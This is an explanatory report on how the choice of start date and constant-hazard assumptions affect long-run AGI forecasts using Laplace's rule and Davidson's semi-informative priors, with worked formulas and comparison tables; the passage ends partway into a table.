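# When to start counting: regime start times and constant hazard rates in long-run technology forecasting

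## What is a regime start time, and why does a long-run forecast need one?

A regime start time is the date from which a forecaster counts failed attempts at a technology that nobody has yet built. The term comes from a style of long-run forecasting that treats the length of the failure as evidence. Researchers have been trying since the 1950s to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do any mental work a person can. Seventy years without success ought to affect estimates of the chances for the next ten. But that count depends on starting in the 1950s. A forecaster who thinks people have always wanted to hand over their work could start in antiquity instead, and would count several thousand years of failure.

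We can't estimate the chance that a new technology will arrive in the obvious way, by dividing the number of times something has happened by the number of chances it had. A technology that does not exist has never arrived, so this method gives it no chance of arriving, next year or ever. The method would have given the same estimate for every technology now in use until the year it arrived.

Forecasters therefore look for a better estimate of the hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. They call each period a trial, and a period that passes without the technology a failed trial. The simplest choice of trial is a calendar year. Forecasters then need a rule for estimating the hazard rate in the next trial from the number of failed trials so far. The oldest such rule was used to estimate the probability that the sun will rise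 tomorrow.

### The sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance from zero to one is equally credible before any sunrises are observed. His answer was the rule of succession, which he gives in words in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). If an event has occurred n times in a row, the probability that it occurs the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

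For a technology that has not yet been developed, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) probability of success after n failures. If every value of the unknown chance of success is equally credible, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the probability that another failure follows the first n, so the probability of a success is 1/(n + 2). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, work through the general case, in which s successes in n trials give a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the share of successes the observer would have seen if the n trials had been preceded by two others, one a success and one a failure.

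Laplace placed "the most ancient epoch of history" 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, in the past and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. He had to choose the 5,000 years himself, because the rule doesn't include a start date. Rathmanner and Hutter write that Laplace believed the Earth to be that old, but his text refers to history, not the planet, so he seems to have started counting where the records start. Someone who counted only 50 years of their own mornings would have reached odds of about 18,000 to one, a hundredth of Laplace's figure.

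Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. Many later critics ignored this warning and attacked the rule for absurdities that come from misusing it. In one example, retold by Rathmanner and Hutter, the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The calculation goes wrong because it ignores everything people know about ageing and assumes that the yearly chance of death is constant, when it changes over a life. Technology forecasts can make both mistakes.

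### Davidson's report on AGI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is the fullest attempt to forecast a technology in this way. Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to inform its work on risks from advanced AI. Davidson defines AGI, the technology being forecast, as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

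His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already drafted a detailed estimate of how much computing power such a system might need and when somebody could afford it. Davidson wanted a second approach that used none of that detail, as he explained in the introduction to his blog post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. He gave most of his results as the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%, and using the same end year made the two figures easy to compare.

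Davidson frames the question as a thought experiment. Suppose a person went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually considered the start of the field of AI. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. What could this person reasonably believe in 2021?

The person in isolation never hears what AI systems can do, and so cannot judge how much of the distance to AGI researchers have covered. Davidson also excludes comparisons between AI systems and the brain, and AI researchers' opinions about when they will succeed. He acknowledges that many people consider the excluded evidence the most important. He offered the result as a starting point, to be adjusted afterwards. In 2021 he thought the gap between existing systems and AGI was a reason to lower the probability of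 AGI in the next few years, while surveys of researchers and Cotra's estimate gave higher probabilities for the coming decades.

A forecast based on so little information is only worth making when better information is scarce or disputed. In one of Davidson's examples, nobody needs such a forecast for the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. People also didn't need one for the number of transistors on a chip, which grew steadily enough to extrapolate.

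### Why Laplace's rule was not enough

From 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 failed years for AGI, so under Laplace's rule the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 20%.

Davidson rejects this number because of what the same rule implies for 1956. With no failures yet, 1/(n + 2) is 1/2, so by this rule the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years (1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91). Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, as people knew in 1956. An estimate that begins far too high is still too high after 64 failures, because only the failures bring it down.

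The rule's forecast also depends on the length of a trial, even though that choice has nothing to do with AI. If each trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. This happens because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long the trial is.

In the online discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader was still inclined to use Laplace's rule. Davidson replied that he was unsure what odds the Dartmouth participants would have given, but that 50% within a year and 90% within a decade would have been too high in any case. When he listed some of the best examples of fast and dramatic technical progress, the average time to reach the milestone was more than 50 years, even though the list omitted failed projects.

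Davidson also argued that Laplace's rule had done badly at predicting the record so far. It gave 64 failures in a row a 1 in 65 chance, while the rule he came to prefer gave them a chance of about 82%. Someone who had divided their confidence between the two rules in 1956 would have almost none left in Laplace's by 2020. The comparison slightly favors Davidson's rule, because he chose its numbers after the 64 failures had happened. He conceded that knowing about them may have influenced him, but thought that if so, it had made his range too cautious.

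### Four inputs and an update rule

Davidson's solution was to keep the structure of Laplace's rule and make its hidden choices explicit. There are four of them.

| Input | What it settles | Laplace's rule applied to AGI | Davidson's preference, with calendar-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (1/N) | The chance of success on the first trial, before any failure | 1/2 | 1/1000 to 1/100, central value 1/300 |
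| Virtual successes (v) | How strongly failures lower the estimate | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Regime start time | When counting begins | 1956 | Mainly 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one chance of success | A calendar year | A calendar year |

The last line is a simplification, since Davidson also ran the calculation with trials defined by growth in research effort and in computing power.

After n failed trials, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is

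E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

Here p is the unknown true chance of success per trial, and E(p) is the forecaster's best estimate of it. The formula comes from imaginary observations, as before. Suppose the forecaster starts with v successes in vN imaginary trials, a share of 1/N. Adding n real failures changes the share to v/(vN + n), which is the formula above. Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule.

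Davidson gives the example of a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. With one virtual success, a traveller who initially put the daily chance of rain at 1/2 would lower it to 1/12, while one who started at 1/50 would lower it only to 1/60. The second estimate changes less because that traveller already expected most days to be dry. Similarly, the harder a forecaster initially thought AGI would be to develop, the less the years of failure change the forecast.

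The number of virtual successes measures how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), from the research group Epoch AI, gives an example in which the estimate starts at 1/100 and 100 failures follow. The estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought the fall to 1/110 was much too small. He also thought that a tenth of a virtual success gave too large a change, since it would take the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600 after only 50 failures.

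The model assumes that the true chance p is the same in every trial, so only the estimate of p falls, because each failure makes it more likely that p was small all along. Davidson calls this assumption unrealistic, but he argues that his results depend far more on the choice of inputs.

The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson drew on four reference classes: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, high-impact technologies that such fields were pursuing in 2020, past developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. The data are best for conjectures, but he considered that class the least relevant. An unsolved conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He described all four arguments as fairly weak and said a reasonable person's numbers could differ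 from his by a factor of three or more.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Davidson's central value of 1/300 therefore implies an even chance of AGI within 299 years of effort, with wide uncertainty, and a 25% chance within the first century. After 64 failures, the yearly estimate is 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 4%, a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. Davidson's overall central estimate was higher, at 8%, because he averaged this result with others that counted research effort and computing power.

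A LessWrong reader, commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. This seems right about research, but it matters less for the calculation, because nobody has to estimate the first year's probability in isolation. A forecaster can estimate how likely success is within 50 or 100 years of serious effort, for which there is some historical evidence, and work backwards to N. This also removes the problem of choosing between months and years as the trial length, because shorter trials get a smaller first-trial probability.

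It does not remove the need to say when the serious effort began.

### Where the count begins

Somebody has to pick a start date to give n a value before the formula can be used. Leaving the date out does not make the forecast neutral, because if the count runs back without limit, n grows without limit and the estimated chance of success shrinks towards zero for any technology.

Davidson defines the regime start time as a time such that failure to develop AGI before it "tells us very little about the probability of success after that time". By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a failure is evidence that a task is hard only if an easier task would have been more likely to succeed in the same circumstances. There were no computers in 1300, so there would have been no AGI that year whether the problem takes 50 years of modern research or 5,000. Since the absence of AGI in 1300 doesn't help distinguish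 these two cases, the forecast doesn't count that year as a failure.

Davidson later described the start time slightly differently, as the beginning of a period in which the event has a significantly heightened probability. His example was the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. Someone estimating its chance of collapse should count only the years since 2003, because it could not have collapsed before it was built. Including the centuries before would make the tower look extremely safe. Even with the right start time, Laplace's rule would have given the Gherkin a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year, so the first-trial probability has to be chosen separately.

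The start time and the first-trial probability, 1/N, can, however, stand in for each other. With one virtual success, a forecaster who begins at 1/10 and sees ten failures now puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/20. Another who begins at 1/20 and has seen no failures gives the same estimate, and the two will respond identically to later trials. Moving the start time back by ten failed trials therefore has the same effect as adding ten to N. Davidson uses this equivalence to suggest that someone who takes failures before 1956 seriously can leave the start time at 1956 and lower the first-trial probability instead.

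The right start date depends on the technology. Davidson remarks that it would be much earlier for turning lead into gold than for AGI, and that the forecaster might also want to put more weight on the possibility that turning lead into gold can't be done. He found 1956 the natural choice for AGI, but allowed that people could defend earlier or later dates.

Davidson's two descriptions of the start time usually give the same date, but they can differ, because the chance of success may rise sharply at some point without having been zero before it. Suppose that for 7,000 years before the rise, the yearly chance was a hundredth of its later level. A forecaster would learn almost nothing from any one of those years, but together they would contain as much opportunity for success as 70 modern years, more than the whole period from 1956 to his report.

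## How much does the forecast change when the start time moves?

Moving the start time back adds failures to the count, and each one lowers the estimated chance of success in the years ahead. The size of the drop depends on how hard the forecaster initially thought the problem was. A short formula covers both effects, and readers can use it to check Davidson's figures by hand.

### The chance of success over several trials

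With one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n), so the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If that trial does fail, there are n + 1 failures, and the chance of yet another is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). The chance that the next m trials all fail is therefore

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success somewhere in the m trials:

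m/(N + n + m − 1).

In Davidson's central case with calendar-year trials, N is 300, n is 64, and m is 16 (the years 2021 to 2036). The formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule uses N = 2, which gives 16/81, or about 20%, the figure Davidson rejected.

Under the formula, the chance of success reaches one half when m equals N + n − 1, which is 363 more years in the central case. Each year added to the beginning of the count delays this date by one year.

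*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the central estimates from Davidson's approach between the 2030s and the middle of this century, depending on the assumptions. That is hard to reconcile with his own overall central estimate, which was only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, even with counts of research effort and computing power included.

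### Five start times compared

Davidson calculated the probability of AGI by 2036 for five start times. Besides 1956, he used 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's. He chose 1650 because philosophers began trying around then to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The case for 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would automate all of it.

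| Start time | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/50, moving the start time from 2000 to 1650 cuts the forecast from 19% to 3.7%. With 1/1000, the same move cuts it only from 1.5% to 1.2%. The earlier start adds 350 failures to the formula's denominator, which was 85 for 1/50 (50 + 20 + 15) and 1,035 for 1/1000. After 370 years of failure, a forecaster who gave the work an even chance of success within about 50 years has good reason to reconsider, much more than one who thought it would take a thousand.

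Laplace's rule, with its very high first-trial probability, is the extreme case. Davidson found that it gives a 43% chance of AGI by 2036 with a start time of 2000 and 7% with a start time of 1800. Much of the trouble with start times comes from using this rule, because it relies almost entirely on the observed failures to bring the forecast down to a realistic level.

With lower first-trial probabilities, the choice between modern start dates hardly matters. At 1/300, starting in 1945, 1956 or 2000 gives a forecast between 4% and 5%. Davidson's uncertainty about the first-trial probability matters far more. With a 1956 start, raising that probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%. After considering other start times and other numbers of virtual successes, he widened his range for calendar-year trials only slightly, from 1.5–9% to 1–10%.

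With a start time of 5000 BC, every forecast falls to about 0.2%. The count then includes about 7,020 failures, which outweigh any value of N in the table. Even Laplace's rule gives 16/7,037, or 0.23%. Estimates that differ twelvefold with a start time of 2000 become almost identical. Davidson calls this result misleading because it assumes that a year in the ancient world had the same chance of success as a modern one.

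All these figures assume one virtual success. With half a virtual success, each failure counts double, so the estimate for the next trial becomes 1/(N + 2n) and the start time matters more. For the central case, with a start time of 1956, using half a virtual success lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Davidson's calculation stops at the end of 2020, so this report extends it to the end of 2026. If AGI as he defined it has not arrived by then, there will have been 70 failures since 1956, with ten years left until the end of 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives a 10/379 chance of AGI in those ten years, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. If the count starts in 5000 BC, there will have been about 7,025 failures, and the same first-trial probability gives 10/7,334, or 0.14%, down from 0.22%. Like the original, this calculation does not include evidence about what AI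 systems can do.

The denominator in the first of these calculations is still 379, because each passing year adds one to n and subtracts one from m. The forecast has fallen almost entirely because less time remains. Six more failures barely change the estimated difficulty of the problem, lowering the chance for a single year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

### Trading an earlier start for a lower first-trial probability

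The formula contains N and n only as a sum, so adding k failures has the same effect as adding k to N. Any start time is therefore equivalent to a 1956 start with a different first-trial probability.

For example, starting in 1650 adds 306 failures to a count that starts in 1956, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1650 gives the same forecasts as 1/606 in 1956. Starting in 2000 leaves out 44 failures, so 1/300 in 2000 is equivalent to 1/256 in 1956. Starting in 5000 BC adds about 6,956 failures, so 1/300 at that date is equivalent to roughly 1/7,256 in 1956.

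The conversion shows that some disagreements about when AI research began make little difference to the forecast. Starting in 1945 instead of 1956 changes N from 300 to 311. Davidson thought a reasonable person's N could differ from his by a factor of three or more, and even starting in 1650 keeps N within that range. Two people who both start in 1956 could therefore disagree more about the next decade than two people who disagree about whether seventeenth-century philosophers were working on AI.

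By contrast, counting from 5000 BC implies a first-trial probability of 1/7,256 in 1956, which gives a century of AI research about a 1.4% chance of producing AGI. Davidson argued that anything below 3% for the first century would be hard to defend, because serious scientific fields have often achieved very ambitious aims. He listed 11 such successes, with a median time of 75 years. His own estimate for the first century was 25%, which he kept conservative to allow for the failures such a list leaves out. Anyone who counts from 5000 BC would have to explain why researchers in 1956 should have been so much more pessimistic than Davidson.

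The forecast depends on the probability of success in the next trial, which N + n determines, so it does not require a true start time. When two forecasters disagree about the date, they can ask each other what chance of success they would have given 1956, the first year of AI research, knowing about all the earlier failures. If their answers match, their forecasts for every later year will also match.

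A forecaster still can't choose the probability and the start date separately, because the probability has to fit the kind of year being counted. Davidson based his 1/300 on a year of sustained research, and he doesn't count a year without any research as a trial. A forecaster who keeps 1/300 but moves the start to 1650 is assuming that a year of seventeenth-century philosophy was as likely to produce AGI as a year of work in a modern research field.

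### Years, months or days

The start time affects a forecast by changing the number of trials, which also depends on how long each trial lasts. Trial length changes the probability of success that Laplace's rule gives for the first decade of research, but forecasters disagree about whether it matters for forecasts made today.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, argued in the comments on Davidson's forum post that the length of a trial makes little difference. Assuming no AGI before 2028, he used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that it arrives by 2036, and got 10.4% counting in years and 10.2% counting in days. The results are close because shorter trials increase n and m in the m-trial formula by the same factor. With twelve trials a year, both are twelve times as large, and only the small number N − 1, which is 1 under Laplace's rule, stays the same. For the 16 years after 2020,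 yearly trials give 16/81, or 19.8%, and monthly trials give 192/961, or 20.0%.

Davidson agreed, but noted that the unit stops mattering only after so much time has passed that, by Laplace's rule, AGI should almost certainly have arrived already. He took the rule's sensitivity to the unit in the early years as a sign that something is wrong with the rule. Both are right about the arithmetic. A forecaster who only wants a number for the next ten years can ignore the unit, but the rule's odd behaviour at the start is still a reason to doubt its assumptions.

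Another of Sempere's reasons for preferring Laplace's rule was that the Dartmouth researchers had been "gloriously optimistic". He quoted their proposal, which said that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of its listed problems in a single summer. These problems included getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. Davidson accepted this as some reason for a higher first-trial probability, though not one as high as 50%. An advance on one or more of these problems would also be much less than AGI.

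The 10% from Laplace's rule and Davidson's overall estimate of 8% rest on different assumptions, though Sempere also thought they were close enough. The 8% assumes only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. When Davidson assumed, as Sempere did, that it would not arrive before the end of 2028, his estimate fell to about 4%. The top of his range was still 9%, but only because he expected research inputs to grow faster than they had in the past.

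Sempere's most interesting objection was that Davidson might be counting the failures twice. Davidson lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is a highly ambitious goal, then lowers the estimate again for each year without success. But perhaps people know the goal is highly ambitious only because researchers have failed to reach it for 65 years. Davidson replied that AGI would have counted as highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate almost all labour. He had also struggled to find a comparable group of technologies that would support a first-trial probability above 1/50. His reply answers most of the objection, but it assumes that people today can judge what would have seemed ambitious in 1956.

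Sempere later set up a test of Laplace's rule in a field where start times are easier to find. In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (2023), he collected 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures and the year each was proposed. The rule predicted, with 90% confidence, that mathematicians would solve between 6 and 16 of them in three years and between 23 and 40 in ten. Switching from yearly to monthly trials again made little difference. For a conjecture proposed 20 years earlier, it raised the predicted chance of a solution in the next year from 4.5% to 4.8%.

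Even in mathematics the start time can be unclear. One reader of Sempere's experiment asked whether mathematicians had tried to square the circle in every year between antiquity and 1882. The date a problem was posed is often easy to find, but it may be a poor guide to when people were working on it. Sempere said in the same discussion that he had come to like Laplace's rule a bit less, because it might not capture the inner structure of what it predicts.

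### A version of the rule with no unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed the need to choose a unit of time. They begin with a region where a seismograph has recorded no earthquakes for ten years, and ask how likely it is that the next ten years will also be quiet. Laplace's rule gives 2/3 if the whole decade is one trial, but 11/21, or about 52%, if each year is a trial. The answers differ because, before any observations, the first calculation assumes a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade and the second assumes only 1/11.

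Their solution is to drop trials and estimate a rate, the average number of events per year. They assume that events arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and look for a prior distribution (initial beliefs about the rate) that stays the same whether one measures time in days or centuries. The only kind that does gives each possible rate a weight proportional to 1 divided by that rate. Under this prior, the rate is exactly as likely to fall between one event a century and one a decade as between one a decade and one a year.

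This prior works once at least one event has happened. With no events, it puts so much weight on extremely low rates that the formula gives no chance of an event in any future period. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success. They get the same answer by taking Laplace's rule and making its trials shorter and shorter, which the m-trial formula makes easy to follow. Suppose there have been T years without an event, the forecast covers the next t years, and each year contains k trials. With N = 2, the chance of success is kt/(kT + kt + 1). As k grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible, leaving

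t/(T + t).

Sevilla and Erdil express the same result as the probability of no event, (1 + t/T)^−1. For the earthquakes, T and t are both ten years, so the probability of another quiet decade is 1/2.

The new rule no longer depends on the unit. Once the forecaster has chosen the period to predict, the forecast depends only on the start time, which determines T, the time since counting began. The next table applies the rule to AGI by 2036, counting failures up to the end of 2020. It compares these newly calculated results with Davidson's figures for a first-trial probability of 1/300.

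| Start time | Years without AGI (T) | Time-invariant rule | Davidson, 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 44% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 64 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | 75 | 18% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | 370 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | About 7,020 | 0.23% | 0.22% |

Moving the start time from 2000 back to 1650 lowers the time-invariant forecast by a factor of more than ten and Davidson's by a factor of about two. A large N dampens the effect of the start time in Davidson's forecast, and the time-invariant rule has no equivalent.

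The start time matters much less for events that have happened before. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile over about seven and a half years. They get 52% if they look back seven years, to the most recent one, 62% if they look back 12 years, to the third most recent, and 56% if they look back to 1906, to the fourteenth most recent. A longer window adds earthquakes as well as quiet years, so the estimated rate stays fairly steady, whereas for a technology that nobody has built, it can only add failures.

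Past events also offer a natural place to start counting. When nobody knows how far back the records are reliable, Sevilla and Erdil recommend starting at the first recorded event and leaving it out of the total, because a window chosen this way always contains that event. This method cannot be used for a technology with no first event.

Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. In Davidson's example, someone who knows only that a building has been standing for a month might guess that it will stand for about another month, but most buildings last far longer. Sevilla and Erdil accept that an approach like Davidson's is better when there are comparable cases to learn from, although they wanted a more rigorous argument for his choice of virtual successes. They offer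 their own rule as a quick estimate for people who don't want to make so many decisions.

The zero-event formula is the same as one that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed for predicting how long something will last from its present age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's rule, traces the rule to the assumption that the forecaster knows of no time scale for the thing in question. That assumption fails for a person, because we know roughly how long people live, and for a kitchen timer set to 30 minutes. It also fails for AGI if the history of other ambitious technologies indicates roughly how long such work takes. Davidson's N brings that history into the forecast as a number of years that does not depend on the chosen start date.

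## What goes wrong when every year since antiquity counts the same?

Counting from 5000 BC gives AGI only about a 0.2% chance of arriving by 2036. But most of the argument for such an early start is true.

### The case for starting in 5000 BC

Davidson considers the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. If so, they have always been attempting what AI researchers attempt, and a count that starts in 1956 leaves out almost all of the failures.

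This argument has some merit. Davidson defines AGI by what the software can do and what it costs, not how it works, so a Bronze Age scribe who wanted automatic bookkeeping wanted a small part of the same thing. An early start also guards against bias. Leaving out failures always raises the forecast probability, so anyone who already expects AGI soon has a motive to find reasons for a late start.

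The argument shows only that people have long had a reason to want something like AGI. The calculation depends on a much stronger claim, that every year since 5000 BC had the same chance of success.

### The same forecast made in 5000 BC

To test that claim, suppose a forecaster in 5000 BC adopts Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, with one virtual success. There are no failures yet, so the chance of success within m years is m/(299 + m). This reaches one half after 299 years, which puts the median date for AGI at about 4700 BC, more than a thousand years before the invention of writing. The forecaster would give AGI a 94% chance of arriving before AD 1 and a 96% chance (6,956/7,255) of arriving before 1956.

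A forecaster in 2020 who makes the same assumption errs in the opposite direction. After about 7,000 years without AGI, it takes another 7,319 years to reach an even chance of it, so the median date is roughly AD 9300.

It might seem that a lower first-trial probability would solve the problem. The next table tries several.

| First-trial probability in 5000 BC | Median date for AGI, as seen from 5000 BC | Chance of AGI before 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036, after failure up to 2020 |
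|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | About 4950 BC | 99% | 0.23% |
| 1/300 | About 4700 BC | 96% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | About 4000 BC | 87% | 0.20% |
| 1/7000 | About AD 2000 | 50% | 0.11% |
| 1/100,000 | About AD 95,000 | 7% | 0.01% |

With a constant chance per year, no first-trial probability gives sensible forecasts for both the years before 1956 and the century of AI research that began then. Lowering it makes the earlier forecast more believable and the later one less so. To keep the chance of AGI before 1956 below one half, the first-trial probability has to be about 1/7000 or lower. But then the century of AI research has only a 0.7% chance of success, far below the 3% that Davidson considered hard to go under.

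Counting from antiquity also inflates the probability that AGI is impossible. Davidson tried an initial 20% probability that it is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1/300 chance of success in the first trial. The 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020 raise the 20% only to 23%. If the count starts in 5000 BC, the same calculation gives 86%.

These conclusions would be fair if people had spent the 7,000 years since 5000 BC on sustained research, but the research field was only 64 years old. Davidson argues that a yearly chance of 1/300, though reasonable at the outset, would not be reasonable after 10,000 years of failed effort. Once the failures greatly outnumber N, the estimate for the next trial is close to v/n, the number of virtual successes divided by the number of failures, and the first-trial probability has almost no effect. He thinks a forecast should behave this way when a project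 has taken far longer than anyone expected.

The ancient forecast and the modern one both go wrong because they give the centuries after 5000 BC far too high a chance of success. The forecaster in 2020 is then very surprised that those centuries produced nothing, and concludes that the problem must be extraordinarily hard.

### How much evidence a failed year provides

Davidson rejects a constant yearly chance because the world changes much faster now than it did in ancient times. Technological progress is faster today by every measure he knew of, including output per person and the productivity of land.

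To see how much this matters, suppose that AGI is either "easy", with a 1/100 chance of success per modern year, or "hard", with a 1/1000 chance, and that a thousand ancient years pass without it. When the chance of success per year is a small number p, the probability of n failures in a row is about e^(−pn).

If an ancient year had the same chance of success as a modern one, the probability of a thousand years of failure would be about e^(−10) if AGI is easy and e^(−1) if it is hard. The failures would therefore favour "hard" by a factor of e^9, or about 8,000 to 1. A forecaster who initially thought the two equally likely would become 99.99% sure that AGI is hard.

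If an ancient year had only a thousandth of the modern chance, the probabilities of a thousand failures are e^(−0.01) and e^(−0.001). Both are close to 1 because success was unlikely either way. The failures are now only about 1.01 times as likely under "hard", so the same forecaster moves from 50% to 50.2% on "hard".

For comparison, the 64 years of research from 1956 to 2020 favour "hard" by about 1.8 to 1. If the ancient rate were a thousandth of the modern one, 64,000 ancient years would provide as much evidence.

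If the yearly chance of success between 5000 BC and 1956 was a hundredth of the modern rate, however, those 6,956 years without success favour "hard" by about 1.9 to 1, slightly more than the modern years do. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the combined chance of success over all the ancient years.

The ancient failures are also evidence about the ancient rate. Suppose a forecaster uses 1/300 for a modern year but can't decide whether an ancient year had the same chance or a thousandth of it. The probability of reaching 1956 without AGI was about 4% at the constant rate and about 98% at the lower one, so the absence of AGI in 1956 favours the lower rate by about 24 to 1. If the forecaster gave the two rates equal credence at first, then after the failures up to 2020 the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.0%, only slightly below the 4.2% that comes from ignoring antiquity.

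This result depends on the first-trial probability. If a forecaster gives even a modern year only a 1/10,000 chance, 7,000 failures at the full rate would not be very surprising, and the odds in favour of the lower rate would be only about 1.7 to 1.

### A hazard rate that changes over time

The general fix is to let the hazard rate change over time in a known way while its overall level remains unknown. The hazard rate at time t is then λw(t), where λ is the unknown hazard rate in an average modern year and w(t) is the known weight of a year relative to that average. The weight averages 1 from 1956 to 2020 and might be 0.001 in the Bronze Age. A higher λ means that AGI is easier to build.

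In a short interval dt, the chance of failure is 1 − λw(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together from the start time to the present gives the probability of no success so far:

e^(−λW).

W is the number of weighted trials, the sum of all the weights since the start time. A thousand years with a weight of 0.001 each together add one weighted trial to W, the same as a single modern year.

The forecaster also needs some initial beliefs about λ. A gamma distribution is convenient, because it covers all positive numbers and is easy to update. It gives each value of λ a density proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies this by the probability of no success so far:

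λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) × e^(−λW) = λ^(α−1) e^(−(β + W)λ).

The result is another gamma distribution, with β + W where β used to be. The updated estimate of λ is therefore its mean,

α/(β + W).

Davidson's rule has almost the same form. In his appendix, a forecaster with α virtual successes and β virtual failures who then sees n real failures estimates the chance of success at α/(α + β + n). The weighted version replaces n with W. The extra α in his denominator comes from counting separate trials, and it disappears when time is continuous.

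To forecast, let M be the number of weighted trials still to come in the period of interest. Averaging the probability of failure over the updated beliefs about λ gives ((β + W)/(β + W + M))^α. With one virtual success, the chance of success is

M/(β + W + M).

If every year since 1956 has a weight of 1 and earlier years have a weight of 0, then W is 64, and M is 16 for the years from 2021 to 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/300 corresponds to a β of 299. The formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, as before.

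A regime start time is a crude way of weighting the past, with a weight of 0 for every year before the date and 1 for every year after it. Davidson describes the 1956 start this way when he compares it with other weightings. Starting in 1956 gives the Bronze Age no weight, while starting in 5000 BC gives it full weight. Most people who think about it would probably choose a weight in between, much closer to zero.

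The formula requires the forecaster to know or guess w(t). It also assumes that the same λ applies in every age, so if AGI is ten times easier than expected, it was ten times easier in the Bronze Age as well. But without any means of building a computer, people may have had no chance of success however easy AGI is, in which case those years should get a weight of zero. And if success requires several steps in order, the chance in a given year depends on how many of them people have already completed, which a fixed set of weights can only approximate.

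### When an earlier start stops mattering

The start time affects the weighted forecast only through W. Moving it back adds the weights of the extra years to W, so the forecast barely changes if those weights are small. If the weights shrink quickly enough going back in time, W approaches a limit, and moving an already early start time further back makes almost no difference.

The next table compares three invented patterns of weights. In all of them, years after 1956 have a weight of 1 and the first-trial probability for a modern year is 1/300. With constant weights, every earlier year also has a weight of 1. In the slow decline, an earlier year has a weight of 100/(100 + a), where a is the number of years between it and 1956. This gives one half in 1856 and about 1/71 in 5000 BC. In the fast decline, the weight halves with every century before 1956. Each entry gives the number of weighted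 trials before 1956, followed by the probability of AGI by 2036.

| Start time | Constant weights | Slow decline | Fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|
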